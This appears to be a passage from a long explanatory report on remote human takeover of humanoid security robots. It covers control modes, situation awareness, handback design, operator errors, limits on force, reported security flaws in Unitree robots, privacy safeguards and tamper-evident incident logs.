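*Hand-in-the-Loop* lets the operator choose between two modes. In a full takeover, the operator's commands largely determine how the robot moves. In shared control, the robot's policy keeps running and the operator's wrist movements add a correction to the arm's motion. The correction fades when the wrist stops moving, so the operator doesn't have to return their hand to a neutral position.

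Shared control would be useful if the robot's hand were about to miss a door handle by 2 centimetres, because the guard could correct its position without controlling the whole arm. These small corrections help only when the policy has the right goal. They won't help if the software has misidentified a person on the floor as a heap of coats and the robot is moving to clear it away. Shared control also has no natural way to stop the robot, because the policy keeps running when the guard's hand is still.

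Li and colleagues compared the modes by how well the recorded corrections trained the policy, so their results don't show which is safer during an incident. Full takeover is the better default there, because the guard knows the policy won't move the robot unexpectedly. Shared control suits a robot that is stuck in an otherwise quiet building.

### Understanding a scene they weren't watching

A guard who controls the robot's arms very well can still do the wrong thing if they misunderstand what is happening. They also need what researchers call *situation awareness*, which includes perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. At the door, the guard has to see the shoe, realise that someone may have put it there to get back in, and expect that person to return.

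Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, explain why taking over is harder from a distance. Someone in the driver's seat probably knows a little about the road even after playing on a tablet, but a remote operator joins without having seen what happened beforehand. Distances are also harder to judge on video, and the sound is usually worse. Extra sensors can make up for some of this.

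In one experiment, people watched videos of traffic and then reproduced the positions of the cars. They needed between 7 and 20 seconds of video to place the cars accurately, and at least 20 seconds to judge how fast the other cars were going.

The figures closest to a guard's situation come from field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles. When a vehicle reported that its plan had failed, for example because the ground was too bumpy, the remote operator took about 29 seconds to understand the situation. When the vehicle couldn't specify the cause, this took 162 seconds. These appear to be the off-road trials in arid and wooded terrain that Scholtz, Antonishek and Young describe in *Operator Interventions in Autonomous Off-Road Driving* (2004).

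Problems without a clear cause may also have been harder to understand, so a better message might not have saved the full 133 seconds. Displays have improved since 2004, and an office corridor is simpler than a wood. Still, the gap is large enough to justify giving a specific reason in every call.

Takeover times for drivers sitting in their cars are much shorter, and applying them to guards would be a mistake. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) report an analysis of 520 takeover cases with an average of 2.72 seconds. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In their review, takeover time ends at the first conscious steering or braking, and a driver can turn the wheel before fully understanding the road ahead. They also note that some drivers take much longer than average, so a system designed for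 the average would rush them.

People can need more warning to understand a situation well than to react quickly. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites studies in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but did best overall with six or seven. In another study, drivers' situation awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds' warning.

Unlike a car approaching an obstacle, a robot that can stand still usually doesn't have to set a deadline for the takeover. The guard can look at the scene and speak to people through the loudspeaker before taking over. Before confirming the takeover, they could mark everyone they can see near the robot. That takes a second or two, and the software could warn them if the robot's sensors have detected someone they missed.

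Camera perspective affected how long remote operators took to decide in a laboratory study where 37 participants assisted a vehicle at a busy junction (Schrank, 2026). Displaying additional sensor data helped make up for poor visibility in fog. A guard might similarly do better by starting with a view from a fixed building camera, then switching to the robot's cameras. If there is smoke, adding heat-sensor data to the video might also help.

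### Handing control back

The guard should decide when to hand control back, because the robot's software can't reliably detect whether an incident is over. The software should be able to reject the transfer if, for example, something is blocking a camera or the robot is in a posture that its control policy can't handle.

In I3L, the operator hands control back by letting go of the controls. The policy resumes 0.3 seconds after the operator releases both grips of the R1 Pro's controls, or 0.5 seconds after they release the Franka arm's controls. The delay keeps a brief slip from ending the takeover. Returning control this way is convenient for training, but a guard who lets go to answer a radio may not expect the robot to start moving.

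A fault in the touch sensor can also return control to the policy. If the sensor is disconnected or its data are more than half a second old, the system treats this as the operator letting go, unless they are using another control. A loose wire could therefore trigger the switch in the middle of an incident. On a security robot, letting go should make the robot hold still, and returning control to the policy should require a separate action. If the guard stops responding, the robot should go into a safe state.

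The policy then needs up-to-date information before it moves the robot. The robot should discard any old plan, take new pictures and read its joint angles. It should also check where it is in the building, what is in its hands and where people are. The Franka arm in I3L follows part of this procedure by holding still until it has a new plan based on current observations.

New pictures don't show everything the guard has done. If the guard has put the shoe in a cupboard, the software's task list may still include removing it, and the robot could start looking for it. The guard should mark the task as finished or add a short note, like the one-sentence descriptions participants gave the planner in the rubbish-collection experiment. The guard should also record changes the robot can't see, such as a door locked behind the robot.

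A robot that resumes where it failed may fail the same way again. In Yin and colleagues' work, the operator released the pedal immediately after preventing a failure, which suited a training system because the policy could try again. A guard should instead move the robot past the problem before handing back control, then watch it for the first few metres.

The guard also has to know whether they or the robot's autonomous policy is in control. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) describes *mode confusion*, in which drivers are unsure whether a car is in manual or automated mode and make wrong assumptions about what it will do. Similarly, a guard might take off the headset thinking the patrol has resumed, while the robot stands in front of an open door waiting for commands. The guard might also try to make the robot reach for something after the policy has resumed, and the two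 sets of commands would conflict.

The robot should keep the only official record of who has control, because it carries out the commands. The record should show whether the software has control, the operator has control, or the robot is holding still. The operator's display should change when the robot confirms a change, not when the operator presses a button.

In one possible handback, the guard asks to return control, and the robot holds still, runs its checks and reports that it is ready. The guard confirms, the policy starts and the display changes to "software". If the robot doesn't receive the confirmation, it continues to hold still. If the robot's final message to the guard is lost, the display should show that control is uncertain until the connection recovers.

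Each takeover should have its own number, which the guard's system attaches to every command. After the guard hands back control, the robot rejects commands with that number, so a late command can't interrupt the patrol. A light on the robot can show people nearby whether a person is controlling it.

### A takeover against the clock

The timeline below follows the shoe incident from the call to the handback. The robot has already paused its policy and sent a message with a specific reason for the call. Most of the durations are assumptions, because no public test has timed every step with a humanoid and a security guard.

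| Time after the call | What happens | Duration | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The guard notices the call and opens it | 5 s | Assumed |
| 0:05 | The guard watches the recording and live video | 29 s | Field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles |
| 0:34 | The guard puts on the headset | 8 s | Assumed |
| 0:42 | The guard matches the robot's pose and confirms | 5 s | Assumed |
| 0:47 | The guard's commands gradually take full effect | 2 s | I3L's setting for a wheeled robot |
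| 0:49 | The guard adapts to the robot's posture | 10 s | Assumed |
| 0:59 | The guard removes the shoe and closes the door | 30 s | Assumed |
| 1:29 | The robot checks its surroundings and the guard hands back control | 5 s | Assumed |
| 1:34 | The patrol resumes | | |

The guard starts to make useful progress after about a minute. If the adaptation stage takes 40 seconds, the longest stabilisation time that Schwarz cites for drivers, the delay rises to a minute and a half. If the robot can't give a reason for its call and the guard needs 162 seconds to understand the scene, the delay rises to 3 minutes and 12 seconds. Designers could save far more time by improving the call than by shortening the ramp.

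The guard can also help before the takeover is complete. They can speak through the loudspeaker as soon as they open the call, and at 34 seconds they know enough to send a colleague or phone the police. If a remote command such as "step back from the door" is enough, they can give it then and skip the headset, pose matching, ramp and adaptation stage, which would take 25 seconds.

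## What the operator can and cannot do during an incident

A guard who has taken over a humanoid can look around and talk to people far more reliably than they can use its hands. Looking and talking may be most of the job. According to a SecurityInformed article on ADT Commercial's plans for the Halodi humanoid, 98% of guards are there to "observe and report". The exact number is somewhat doubtful, since a high figure helps a company with robots to sell.

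### Looking, speaking and checking identity cards

Of the tasks an operator can do through a humanoid, inspecting a scene more closely has the best evidence. In July 2024 Nadia, a two-legged humanoid from the Florida research institute IHMC, searched several rooms of a mock building in 7 minutes and 45 seconds. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, 2026) reports that Nadia also cleared a blocked doorway and moved furniture to find a hidden object. Nadia used movements that engineers had prepared, so a guard could probably start a similar search with a remote command. A person on site would still notice things the robot has no sensor for, such as the smell of burning plastic.

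An operator needs only a loudspeaker and a microphone on the robot to talk with people nearby. Remote staff already do this through Knightscope's wheeled robots, and the same equipment works on a humanoid. It is less clear whether people will do what the operator asks, and there seems to be no public test of this with a humanoid guard.

To check an identity card, the guard could ask a visitor to hold it up to the robot's camera, compare the photograph with the visitor's face and look up the name in the building's records. This is plausible but unproven. The wheeled robot at San Antonio's airport had trouble scanning badges. ADT promised that its humanoid would present its own badge to door readers, which would let the robot through a door but wouldn't help identify anyone. If the card looks false or the visitor refuses to show it, someone on site has to deal with the visitor.

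### Opening doors and moving objects

Robots have become much faster at opening doors, mostly without direct control. In 2015 IHMC's operators got a humanoid through a door by placing a virtual door over the robot's 3D scan of the real one and reviewing its planned footsteps. By June 2023 Nadia could go through a push door by itself in 36 seconds. In March 2024 it went through a spring-loaded door in 14 seconds without stopping.

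How reliably humanoids can get through doors is harder to judge. When Nadia tried three doors in a row in July 2024, it walked through the first two in 48 seconds and fell after opening the third. In January 2026 another humanoid, a Unitree H1-2, opened the same lever-handled door 32 times, but it stood in one place without walking through. Calvert's team also adapted its software to a real break-room door in March 2026. A security company could likewise adapt the software to each type of door in a building, so the guard would only have to choose the door.

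Direct control is still useful for a door that nobody has prepared the robot for. In 2023, an operator wearing a headset could use Nadia's arms to push doors open and clear debris while the robot stood still. The operator could also use joysticks to make Nadia walk, but not while it was copying their arm movements. This is a problem at doors that close by themselves, because the robot has to hold the door with one hand while it walks through.

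Humanoids can also pick up and move light objects. In January 2024, Nadia picked up a shoe and put it in a box, again using prepared movements. Pulling a shoe out from under a heavy door is harder because something has to hold the door open. 1X's household robot NEO can't handle very heavy, hot or sharp things, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. A guard operating a similar robot would need a colleague on site to deal with broken glass, a smouldering bin or a cabinet that has fallen on someone.

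### Guiding people out and entering smoke

A humanoid could guide people out of a building by speaking, pointing and shining a light, but this is only a proposal. The building's loudspeakers reach everyone at once, and a robot in a crowded corridor takes up space that people need. The robot may be more useful for checking rooms after most people have left. Someone who can't manage the stairs needs human help.

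ADT suggested that infrared cameras would let its humanoid go to the source of a fire alarm while people evacuated, but the 2022 prototype couldn't enter smoke. Even a robot that can see through smoke has to withstand the heat, and its operator may lose the connection.

The closest current product is Roger, a humanoid that the start-up Minerva Humanoids presented in October 2026 for work with bombs, gas leaks and high-voltage equipment. An operator in a headset controls its arms and body while its software handles balance. Antipov (2026) reports in *Roger* that Minerva had shown the robot at a NATO bomb-disposal centre in Slovakia and planned its first paid trials for that autumn. Minerva hasn't disclosed the robot's speed, battery life, carrying capacity or precision. A guard shouldn't send any humanoid into smoke unless the maker has tested it in smoke, and rescuing people from a fire remains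 a job for firefighters.

### Joysticks, headsets and motion capture

A joystick is enough to walk a robot down a corridor or turn its camera. ADT's humanoid also had a map on which the guard could click a destination. A guard can start using either control quickly and still watch other screens.

A headset with two hand controllers doesn't track the guard's legs, so the guard needs a joystick for walking or software that works out the leg movements. Motion capture tracks the legs too, using either a full suit or a few sensors strapped to the body.

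Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHLM*, compared three control methods on a Unitree G1 humanoid with grippers instead of hands:

- With *decoupled control*, the operator's head and wrists set the pose of the upper body, and separate commands set the robot's walking speed and height.
- With *three-point control*, the robot also follows the operator's head and wrists, but a learned planner turns joystick commands into leg movements.
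- With *whole-body control*, a headset, two hand controllers and two leg trackers capture the operator's movements, and software converts them into targets for all 29 of the robot's body joints.

For each control method, the researchers recorded 40 demonstrations of every task the method allowed, then trained one policy on all of them. The policy attempted each task five times. The table shows the average share of the task completed, with the average number of footsteps in brackets.

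| Control method | Put a can on a mat | Move a cup to a lower shelf | Put a bottle in a pedal bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 67% (42) | 93% (38) | Impossible |
| Three-point | 40% (12) | Impossible | Impossible |
| Whole-body | 87% (12) | 80% (11) | 85% (10) |

Five attempts are too few to rank decoupled and whole-body control on the first two tasks, since the standard errors range from about 7 to 15 percentage points. The tests show more clearly that an operator using three-point control couldn't make the robot squat to the lower shelf, and that only whole-body control let the robot press the bin's pedal with its foot.

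These scores come from trained policies, so they don't measure how well a guard would do the same tasks live. The recordings of the human operators are more direct evidence. In the can task, the robot's body shook more than twice as much under decoupled control as under whole-body control. That shaking could make it harder for a guard to read a label or keep a camera on someone's face.

Whole-body control would let a guard make the robot kneel beside a collapsed person or hold a door with its foot, but the guard has to put on leg trackers first and needs enough floor space to move. Hu and colleagues' system also waits for 0.2 seconds of the operator's movement before following it, which smooths the robot's motion but adds to the delay. For most incidents, a headset, hand controllers and a joystick are probably better, with a button that makes the robot kneel by itself.

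### Why the software keeps the balance

An operator who moves the robot's arms also changes the forces on its body. If a guard has the robot pull on a stiff door, the door pulls back and tips the robot towards its toes. The guard doesn't feel that pull, so they don't lean back as they would if they were pulling the door themselves.

A simple model of balance shows how quickly this becomes a problem. The robot can stay up without taking a step as long as the following distance doesn't reach past its toes:

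distance = x + v√(h/g) + Fz/(mg)

For the robot's centre of mass, x is the distance in front of the ankles, v is the forward speed and h is the height above the floor. F is the pull of the door, z is the height of the handle, m is the robot's mass and g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared.

If a 60-kilogram robot stands with its centre of mass 0.9 metres high, directly above its ankles, and pulls a handle 1 metre high with a force of 50 newtons (roughly the weight of 5 kilograms), the pressure under its feet must be centred 8.5 centimetres in front of its ankles to keep it balanced. If the robot is also swaying forward at 0.2 metres per second, that distance grows by 6 centimetres to 14.5. Its toes are only 12 centimetres in front of its ankles, so it has to step forward or let go.

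The robot's software can measure pull and sway and respond in a fraction of a second, which a guard on a delayed connection can't do. Software already handled balance on the Atlas humanoids that several teams entered in the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, a disaster-robot contest run by the American military's research agency.

### A slow afternoon with NEO

Even with automatic balance, a humanoid can be slow and unsteady under human control. In October 2025, Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried 1X's NEO while an operator in a headset controlled it. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025) quotes her as saying the robot "nearly toppled over while closing the dishwasher" and took two minutes to fold a shirt. It took five minutes to load three items into the dishwasher, according to DroneXL (2025).

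Notebookcheck's *Humanoid home robot tested* reports that a remotely operated humanoid took 1 minute and 7 seconds to fetch a bottle of water, and that the refrigerator door caused most of the trouble. The operator knew how a refrigerator works, so the difficulty lay in the robot's body or its controls. Road to VR attributes the slow movements mainly to the operator's inability to feel what the robot touches, and compares the work to pouring wine with numb hands. This explanation is plausible, but the trial didn't separate the effect of missing touch from the effects of network delay or the strength of the robot's arms.

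This was one journalist's trial of an early robot, and a guard with a different humanoid might do better, but it suggests that the 30 seconds assumed for removing the shoe and closing the door is optimistic. The Russian magazine Computerra reported in October 2026 that 1X was selling NEO while an operator in a headset still controlled it.

### Mistakes that operators make

Operators can fail to notice what the robot's body is doing. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations*, Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues (2025) had an experienced operator use a laboratory robot arm to tighten a bolt after a simulated breakdown of its powered driver. The operator succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. In the other, the arm collided with itself and the operator did not notice, even though a screen showed the arm's full posture.

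A humanoid's two arms, torso and legs can hit each other, and a guard's attention is on the person in front of the robot, so the software should prevent these collisions. The bolting operator also had a control device that passed contact forces back to their hand. Most headset controllers don't do this, so the 95% success rate is probably higher than a guard could achieve.

Pagliara and colleagues list four other ways human control can fail. The operator may push too hard, move a joint to its limit, run out of reach before the job is done or act on a delayed image. They also cite a study of remote bolting at the JET fusion reactor, in which actions outside the normal procedure took up about 30% of the working time. Individual delays, mostly caused by slight misalignments, lasted from 12 seconds to more than 10 minutes.

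Time pressure makes such mistakes more likely, as the 2015 DARPA contest showed. Robots had to drive a car, open a door, turn a valve and use a drill, among other tasks, while their operators worked at a distance. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* (Atkeson, Babu and colleagues) collects the teams' own accounts. Each of the top six teams made a major operator error that led to a fall, a reset or long delay, or a failed task.

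Atkeson and colleagues found that hurrying caused trouble for the operators, even though they had practised for months, but found no robot that had lost control because it was moving too fast. A guard who takes over a robot twice a month during real incidents would have much less practice and perhaps more stress. The teams gave their accounts voluntarily, and the researchers had some interest in blaming haste because they had competed with a deliberately slow approach. But the teams were admitting their own mistakes, which makes the main finding fairly convincing.

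*NimbRo Rescue* (2018), a paper by one of the teams, describes such a mistake. The team's operator triggered the wrong movement, and the interface had no protection against dangerous commands. In the same run, the robot, which had legs ending in wheels, got caught on debris. The team hadn't practised for this, and the motors overheated while the operators tried to free it.

Operators also forget what is behind the robot. At a later contest for remotely controlled robots, one operator backed a robot into boulders they didn't know about and tipped it over, according to *Team Northeastern's Approach to ANA XPRIZE Avatar Final Testing* (2023). The only teams whose humanoids didn't fall had replaced the legs with wheels. A guard should have a rear camera or an automatic stop before backing the robot away from an intruder.

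Stopping early can prevent a fall. *NO FALLS, NO RESETS*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, describes software that detects danger, stops the current movement and lets a remote operator step in. When the team's robot nearly pushed itself over during the drill task, the software froze it, and the operator then moved it back to a stable position. The software used an estimate, much like the balance formula above, that combines the robot's position and speed with outside forces.

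However, stopping a humanoid mid-step can also make it fall. *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019) reports 33 timed runs of a humanoid in bomb-disposal tests, of which 19 succeeded. One fall happened when the robot had paused after hitting a bumper and its walking movement was then cut short. Most of the other failures came from faulty sensor readings or position estimates, which a more careful operator couldn't have prevented. Operators did slow the runs, since even in the best one the robot spent half the time waiting for them.

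### The trespasser and the DroneDog

An attack on a four-legged robot shows how much a guard can achieve without any of this. On 24 December 2023, a DroneDog, a patrol robot that Asylon builds on Boston Dynamics' Spot, came round a container in a Californian utility yard and found a woman with bolt cutters who had cut through the fence. Asylon's co-founder, Brent McLaughlin, recounts the incident in ASIS International's *Lessons Learned from Letting the DroneDogs Out*.

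The woman yelled at the robot, crawled through the hole and threw rocks at it, but missed. She then tried to push it over, but it steadied itself. After chasing it, she tried to steal some spools of copper cable. An operator watching the video had meanwhile alerted guards on site, who began to respond, and she fled without the cable. McLaughlin estimated that this saved the client $10,000 to $20,000.

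Direct control might have helped a little. The operator could have kept the robot out of her reach and its camera on her face, or perhaps led her away from the cable. But steering takes attention, and the most valuable thing the operator did was alert the guards. If steering had delayed the alert by a minute, she might have escaped with the cable.

Arms would have added even less. A guard could have used a humanoid to hold on to a spool, but struggling over it with an angry person could easily make a two-legged robot fall. The arms would also have given her something to grab. The robot needed to stay upright and keep filming, and its software could keep it upright without the guard's help.

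The story, which comes from the robot's maker, shows why a site with a robot still needs people who can get to the scene. The approaching guards, rather than the robot, may have driven her away.

### When to send the robot and when to send a person

Security teams send a robot mainly to keep guards from getting hurt if the intruder is armed or the room is full of gas. Damage to the robot costs only money. If the robot is already in the building, it may also reach the scene minutes before a guard does.

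The guard can also speak to people through the robot, for example to tell an intruder that the police are coming or to ask an injured person where it hurts. The guard may also be able to calm frightened people, since emergency call handlers do this every day by voice alone.

The opposing argument is that calming someone down needs a human presence. A person on site can sit beside someone, offer them a coat and notice that their hands are shaking. They can also show that they are taking a risk to help. A voice from a metal body may frighten a confused person, and an angry person may feel free to attack a machine. The DroneDog did not seem to calm the woman in the utility yard, who shouted at it and then threw rocks, though she might have attacked a human guard too.

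A lost visitor probably needs only directions, while someone who is drunk, grieving or threatening to hurt themselves needs a trained human as soon as possible. The guard shouldn't have to choose between these responses at the start. They can speak through the robot while a colleague is on the way, then move the robot back when the colleague arrives.

### Using force

A guard shouldn't use a humanoid to restrain anyone, because there is no good evidence that a humanoid can do this safely and most guarding work doesn't require it. According to SecurityInformed, most guarding contracts restrict physically tackling offenders, though the public often assumes guards may do so. A guard who isn't allowed to grab someone in person shouldn't be able to do it through a robot.

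Boston Dynamics' licence forbids customers from turning its robots into weapons, and Asylon's DroneDog is unarmed. A ban on weapons doesn't settle whether an unarmed humanoid may hold someone's wrist or block a doorway, so a security company needs its own written rule. The rule could allow the robot to film and speak from a distance, but forbid it from grabbing, pushing or cornering anyone.

The physical danger comes from the missing sense of touch. Many robot arms behave like springs. If something blocks the hand, the arm pushes harder as the commanded position moves further ahead:

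force = stiffness × (commanded position − actual position)

Suppose a guard moves the robot's hand towards a person's arm at 10 centimetres per second. If the round-trip delay is 0.4 seconds and the guard takes 0.7 seconds to react, the commanded position moves 11 centimetres past the point of contact before the guard's correction takes effect. At a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, the hand then presses with 110 newtons, about the weight of 11 kilograms. At 200 newtons per metre, it presses with 22 newtons. A struggling person would increase the force by pulling against the robot's grip.

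An arm that yields on contact is much safer than a stiff one. When Pagliara and colleagues drove their arm's tool onto a misaligned bolt, the force peaked at 163 newtons with stiff control and 50 newtons with yielding control. The stiff arm triggered its safety stop in all 20 trials and the yielding one in none. But even 50 newtons, which is harmless on a bolt, would be harmful on someone's throat.

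Better hands will solve only part of this problem. In July 2026 1X presented new hands for NEO with touch sensors and force control. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes them as impressive hardware that still needs reliable autonomy. According to *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026), the fingers can sense pressure and slipping, and the hand can support a grape from below instead of squeezing it harder. These sensors could help a guard hold a door handle or an identity card without damaging it. They wouldn't detect the robot's forearm pressing on someone's chest, or stop the robot from falling on a person who pulled it off balance.

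Some contact may still be justified in an emergency, for example if a collapsed person is lying against a door and smoke is coming in. The guard should first check whether someone on site can get there in time. If nobody can, the guard should use the lowest stiffness and speed that will work, and start with a light touch to allow for the adaptation stage. The guard can let a suspected thief leave and give the police the recording.

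## Unauthorised access, privacy and legal responsibility

A connection that lets a guard control a humanoid from another building could let a burglar do the same. The burglar would gain cameras and microphones inside the site, hands that may be able to open a door, and a machine heavy enough to injure someone. Removing remote control would prevent this, but then nobody could help the robot remotely or use it to help other people.

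ZME Science's *These robot dogs kept going viral on social media* describes a remote-access service that was a weak point in an older robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree. Unitree blamed hackers who had illegally obtained the service's management key, and said such services are common in robotics. If so, buyers of any robot should ask its maker who holds the management keys.

### Five protections against misuse

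The first protection is verified identity, because a stolen password shouldn't be enough to move a robot. In its reply to Senator Markey, Waymo says that remote agents for its driverless cars need hardware-based proof of identity as well as a login, and can work only from company computers. It says the cars and the support system also verify each other, which keeps out an impostor's computer. These checks don't stop an authorised guard from misusing the robot.

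Requiring permission for each session makes unauthorised access harder. The robot accepts control only for an open call, and the permission expires when the call ends, so an employee can't use the robot to look around a client's offices at night out of boredom. A guard will sometimes need to take over without a call, since the robot can miss an incident. The system should allow this immediately, but notify the site owner and have a supervisor review the reason afterwards.

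*Limits by place and task* reduce the damage an intruder can do after getting past the login. A guard using a robot to answer a call in the lobby doesn't need to open the server room. Waymo's agents can use only the features they have passed a test for, and they have no access to the system that enforces this. A security robot should enforce its limits on board, because otherwise someone who breaks into the operations centre's computers could remove the limits from every robot at once.

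Some security mistakes affect a whole fleet. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that a researcher could access 13 million conversations from what appeared to be all of the company's active robots. These were companion robots, not humanoids, but a similar mistake in a fleet of robot guards could expose every client's building.

An on-site stop button still works when the remote protections fail, provided it doesn't depend on the network. It should make a walking robot lower itself safely instead of cutting its power. A burglar can press the button too, so pressing it should set off an alarm, and the robot should stay stopped until someone on site resets it.

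The last protection is a record that nobody can secretly alter. It discourages misuse by staff and helps investigators find out who was in control of the robot, but it can't stop an attack in progress.

### Security flaws in Unitree's robots

Several of the laboratory experiments described earlier used Unitree's G1 humanoid, which has also attracted much attention from security researchers. When researchers revealed hidden remote access in a Unitree robot dog in 2025, the company said its newer dogs and its humanoids had a more secure version and were unaffected, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025).

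Later that year, researchers disclosed a different flaw that did affect the humanoids. It could let someone nearby take full control of a robot, and a hijacked robot might have been able to hijack others close to it. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that Unitree stopped answering the researchers in July and that they then decided to publish. On 29 September Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to customers.

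Two more flaws became public in August 2026, and either could give an outsider full control of the G1's EDU version. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) warned that it was still unverified which software versions fixed them. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), a December round-up of flaws in several makers' robots, found that only some of the flaws had fixes.

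A robot can also leak information when nobody has broken into it. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) found in *Cybersecurity AI* that a Unitree G1 sent sensor and status data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator, which they argue violates European privacy law. In a statement quoted in PC Gamer's *Exploit found in humanoid robots capable of creating a robot botnet*, Unitree said that it collects no private or sensitive data without the user's authorisation. The two accounts may differ because they define "sensitive" and "authorisation" differently, but even data about a robot's movements could be useful to a burglar targeting a guarded building.

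Mayoral-Vilches founded a robot security company, so he benefits from public concern. But other researchers also found flaws, and Unitree acknowledged the need for fixes. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues called the G1's security design the most mature they had seen in commercial robotics, which is more worrying because robots that fewer people have examined may well be worse.

A safety certificate is not evidence that a robot can resist a deliberate attack. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) makes this point about a four-legged robot certified for explosive atmospheres. A buyer can ask the maker how quickly it has fixed past flaws and how many years it will supply updates. The buyer's network staff can also record everything the robot sends during a week of patrols, and check whether the robot still works when they block all connections except the one to the operations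 centre.

### Which of NEO's privacy safeguards suit a guard

1X has had to address privacy because its staff control NEO inside people's homes. According to Road to VR, the owner schedules the sessions and can put parts of the home off limits, and the robot could blur out people. Its founder, Børnich, presents privacy as a trade in which owners who share more data get a more useful robot. "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better," he said.

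Owners can schedule remote sessions for laundry, but they can't predict when a burglary will happen. A site owner could instead approve sessions in advance for certain kinds of events, such as door alarms and people on the floor, and be notified of every session. This would still cover only the owner's consent. Employees, cleaners and visitors haven't agreed to the trade Børnich describes and may have no practical way to refuse it.

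Blurring people is a good default when a guard is freeing a stuck robot or a technician is recording training data. During an incident, however, the guard may need to see people clearly to compare a visitor with an identity card, describe an intruder to the police or check whether an injured person's lips are turning blue. The guard should be able to remove the blur for the length of a call by giving a reason, which the robot records.

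Blurring video on the robot before sending it protects privacy better than blurring it at the operations centre, because by then the clear pictures have already left the building. The robot can still store an encrypted original for the police. Blurring reduces exposure but does not guarantee anonymity, because the software can fail to recognise a person.

Making some areas off-limits to the robot suits guards well, because a patrol has little reason to enter toilets, changing rooms or a company doctor's office. The rule is harder to apply when someone collapses in one of these rooms. The robot could then stop at the door and let the guard speak and listen through it while a person on site goes in. If nobody is on site, a second guard could approve a single entry by the robot.

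These safeguards don't control what happens to the recordings later. The company should need separate permission to use footage of a medical emergency as training data, even if it might be valuable for that purpose. Access to the recordings should also expire, because a guard who needed to see someone's face during an incident rarely needs to see it again a month later.

The OECD's *Privacy Risks Highlighted as 1X Technologies Launches NEO Humanoid Robot for Homes* lists NEO as a potential hazard because operators could see into homes, but it mentions no actual harm. An AI system wrote the entry, so it shows little more than that people are worried. Such worries can still end a programme. According to 404 Media, New York's police returned a leased robot dog in 2021 after a public outcry over surveillance.

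### Telling people that a guard is watching

People can't tell by looking at a humanoid whether software or a guard is moving it, or whether a guard is watching through its cameras. A sign at the entrance should explain that remote staff may see and hear through the robot, who employs them and how to ask for a recording. The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, requires companies to provide much of this information when they collect personal data. Sound needs separate attention because some American states, including California, require everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records it.

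A light that shows when a guard has control is enough for someone who knows what it means, but a visitor will better understand a spoken message such as "A security guard is now controlling this robot." An injured person then knows they can ask a question and get an answer from a human.

A separate light to show that a guard is watching would be less wise, because it would also let a burglar see when nobody is watching. People should assume that someone may be watching whenever the robot is switched on.

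The EU's AI Act requires makers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. It does not require anyone to announce that a human has taken over from the AI, so a security company has to adopt that rule itself.

### The humanoid in the Saratov shop

In late August 2026, a customer in an electronics shop in the Russian city of Saratov held out his hand to a humanoid robot. When it didn't respond, he gave it a light, joking push. A few seconds later the robot began to punch and kick, and two employees struggled to stop it, according to Monitor's *Robot v ruski trgovini napadel stranko* (2026). Novinky's *Zákazník v ruském obchodě strčil do humanoida, ten zaútočil* (2026) reports that staff managed to switch it off fairly quickly.

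Nobody outside the shop seems to know what controlled the robot. Ameesha S (2026) reported in *Humanoid Robot Attacks Man After Being Pushed At Russian Electronics Store* that viewers asked whether someone was operating it remotely, and OECD's *Humanoid Robot Attacks Customer in Russian Electronics Store* leaves the question open. People suspected a publicity stunt because the shop published the video itself. iXBT.com (2026) adds that a woman behind the counter looked almost unconcerned.

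The first punch came a few seconds after the push. A robot recovering its balance reacts in a fraction of a second, so the blows probably weren't a clumsy attempt to stay upright. The delay could mean that a person pressed a button to start a stored martial-arts routine, or that the software was slow. It isn't possible to tell which from the video, but a good log could show it.

| Possible explanation | What the log would show |
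|---|---|
| The robot's policy chose the movements | No open operator session, and policy commands that match the movements |
| An operator controlled the robot directly | A session under a named user, with a steady stream of commands |
| Someone started a stored routine | One command from an identified device, followed by movements that match the routine |
| An intruder took control | Commands from an unknown source, or an unexplained gap |
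| The robot was trying to stay upright | A push in the motion sensors, then commands from the balance controller almost at once |

To tell these explanations apart, the robot has to record where every command came from, who was logged in, and whether the software or a person had control. It also has to record both the command it received and the one it carried out, because a safety filter may have changed the movement. The log should include the software version, the sensor readings around the push and any use of the stop button.

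All times in the log should come from the robot's own clock. Suppose the push came half a second before a guard's command. If the log takes the command's time from the guard's computer, and that computer's clock is one second behind, the command will seem to have come first and the guard will appear to have started the fight.

### Making the log hard to falsify

The company that keeps the log may be the one that has most to lose from it. A standard remedy is to give each entry a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from the entry's contents and the fingerprint before it:

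fingerprint(n) = H(entry(n), fingerprint(n − 1))

Here n is the entry's number and H is the function that calculates the fingerprint. If someone changes entry 50, its fingerprint and all the later ones change. A dishonest company could recalculate the whole chain, so the robot should send its newest fingerprint every few seconds to an independent party, such as the site owner's insurer. The altered chain would not match the fingerprints the insurer holds.

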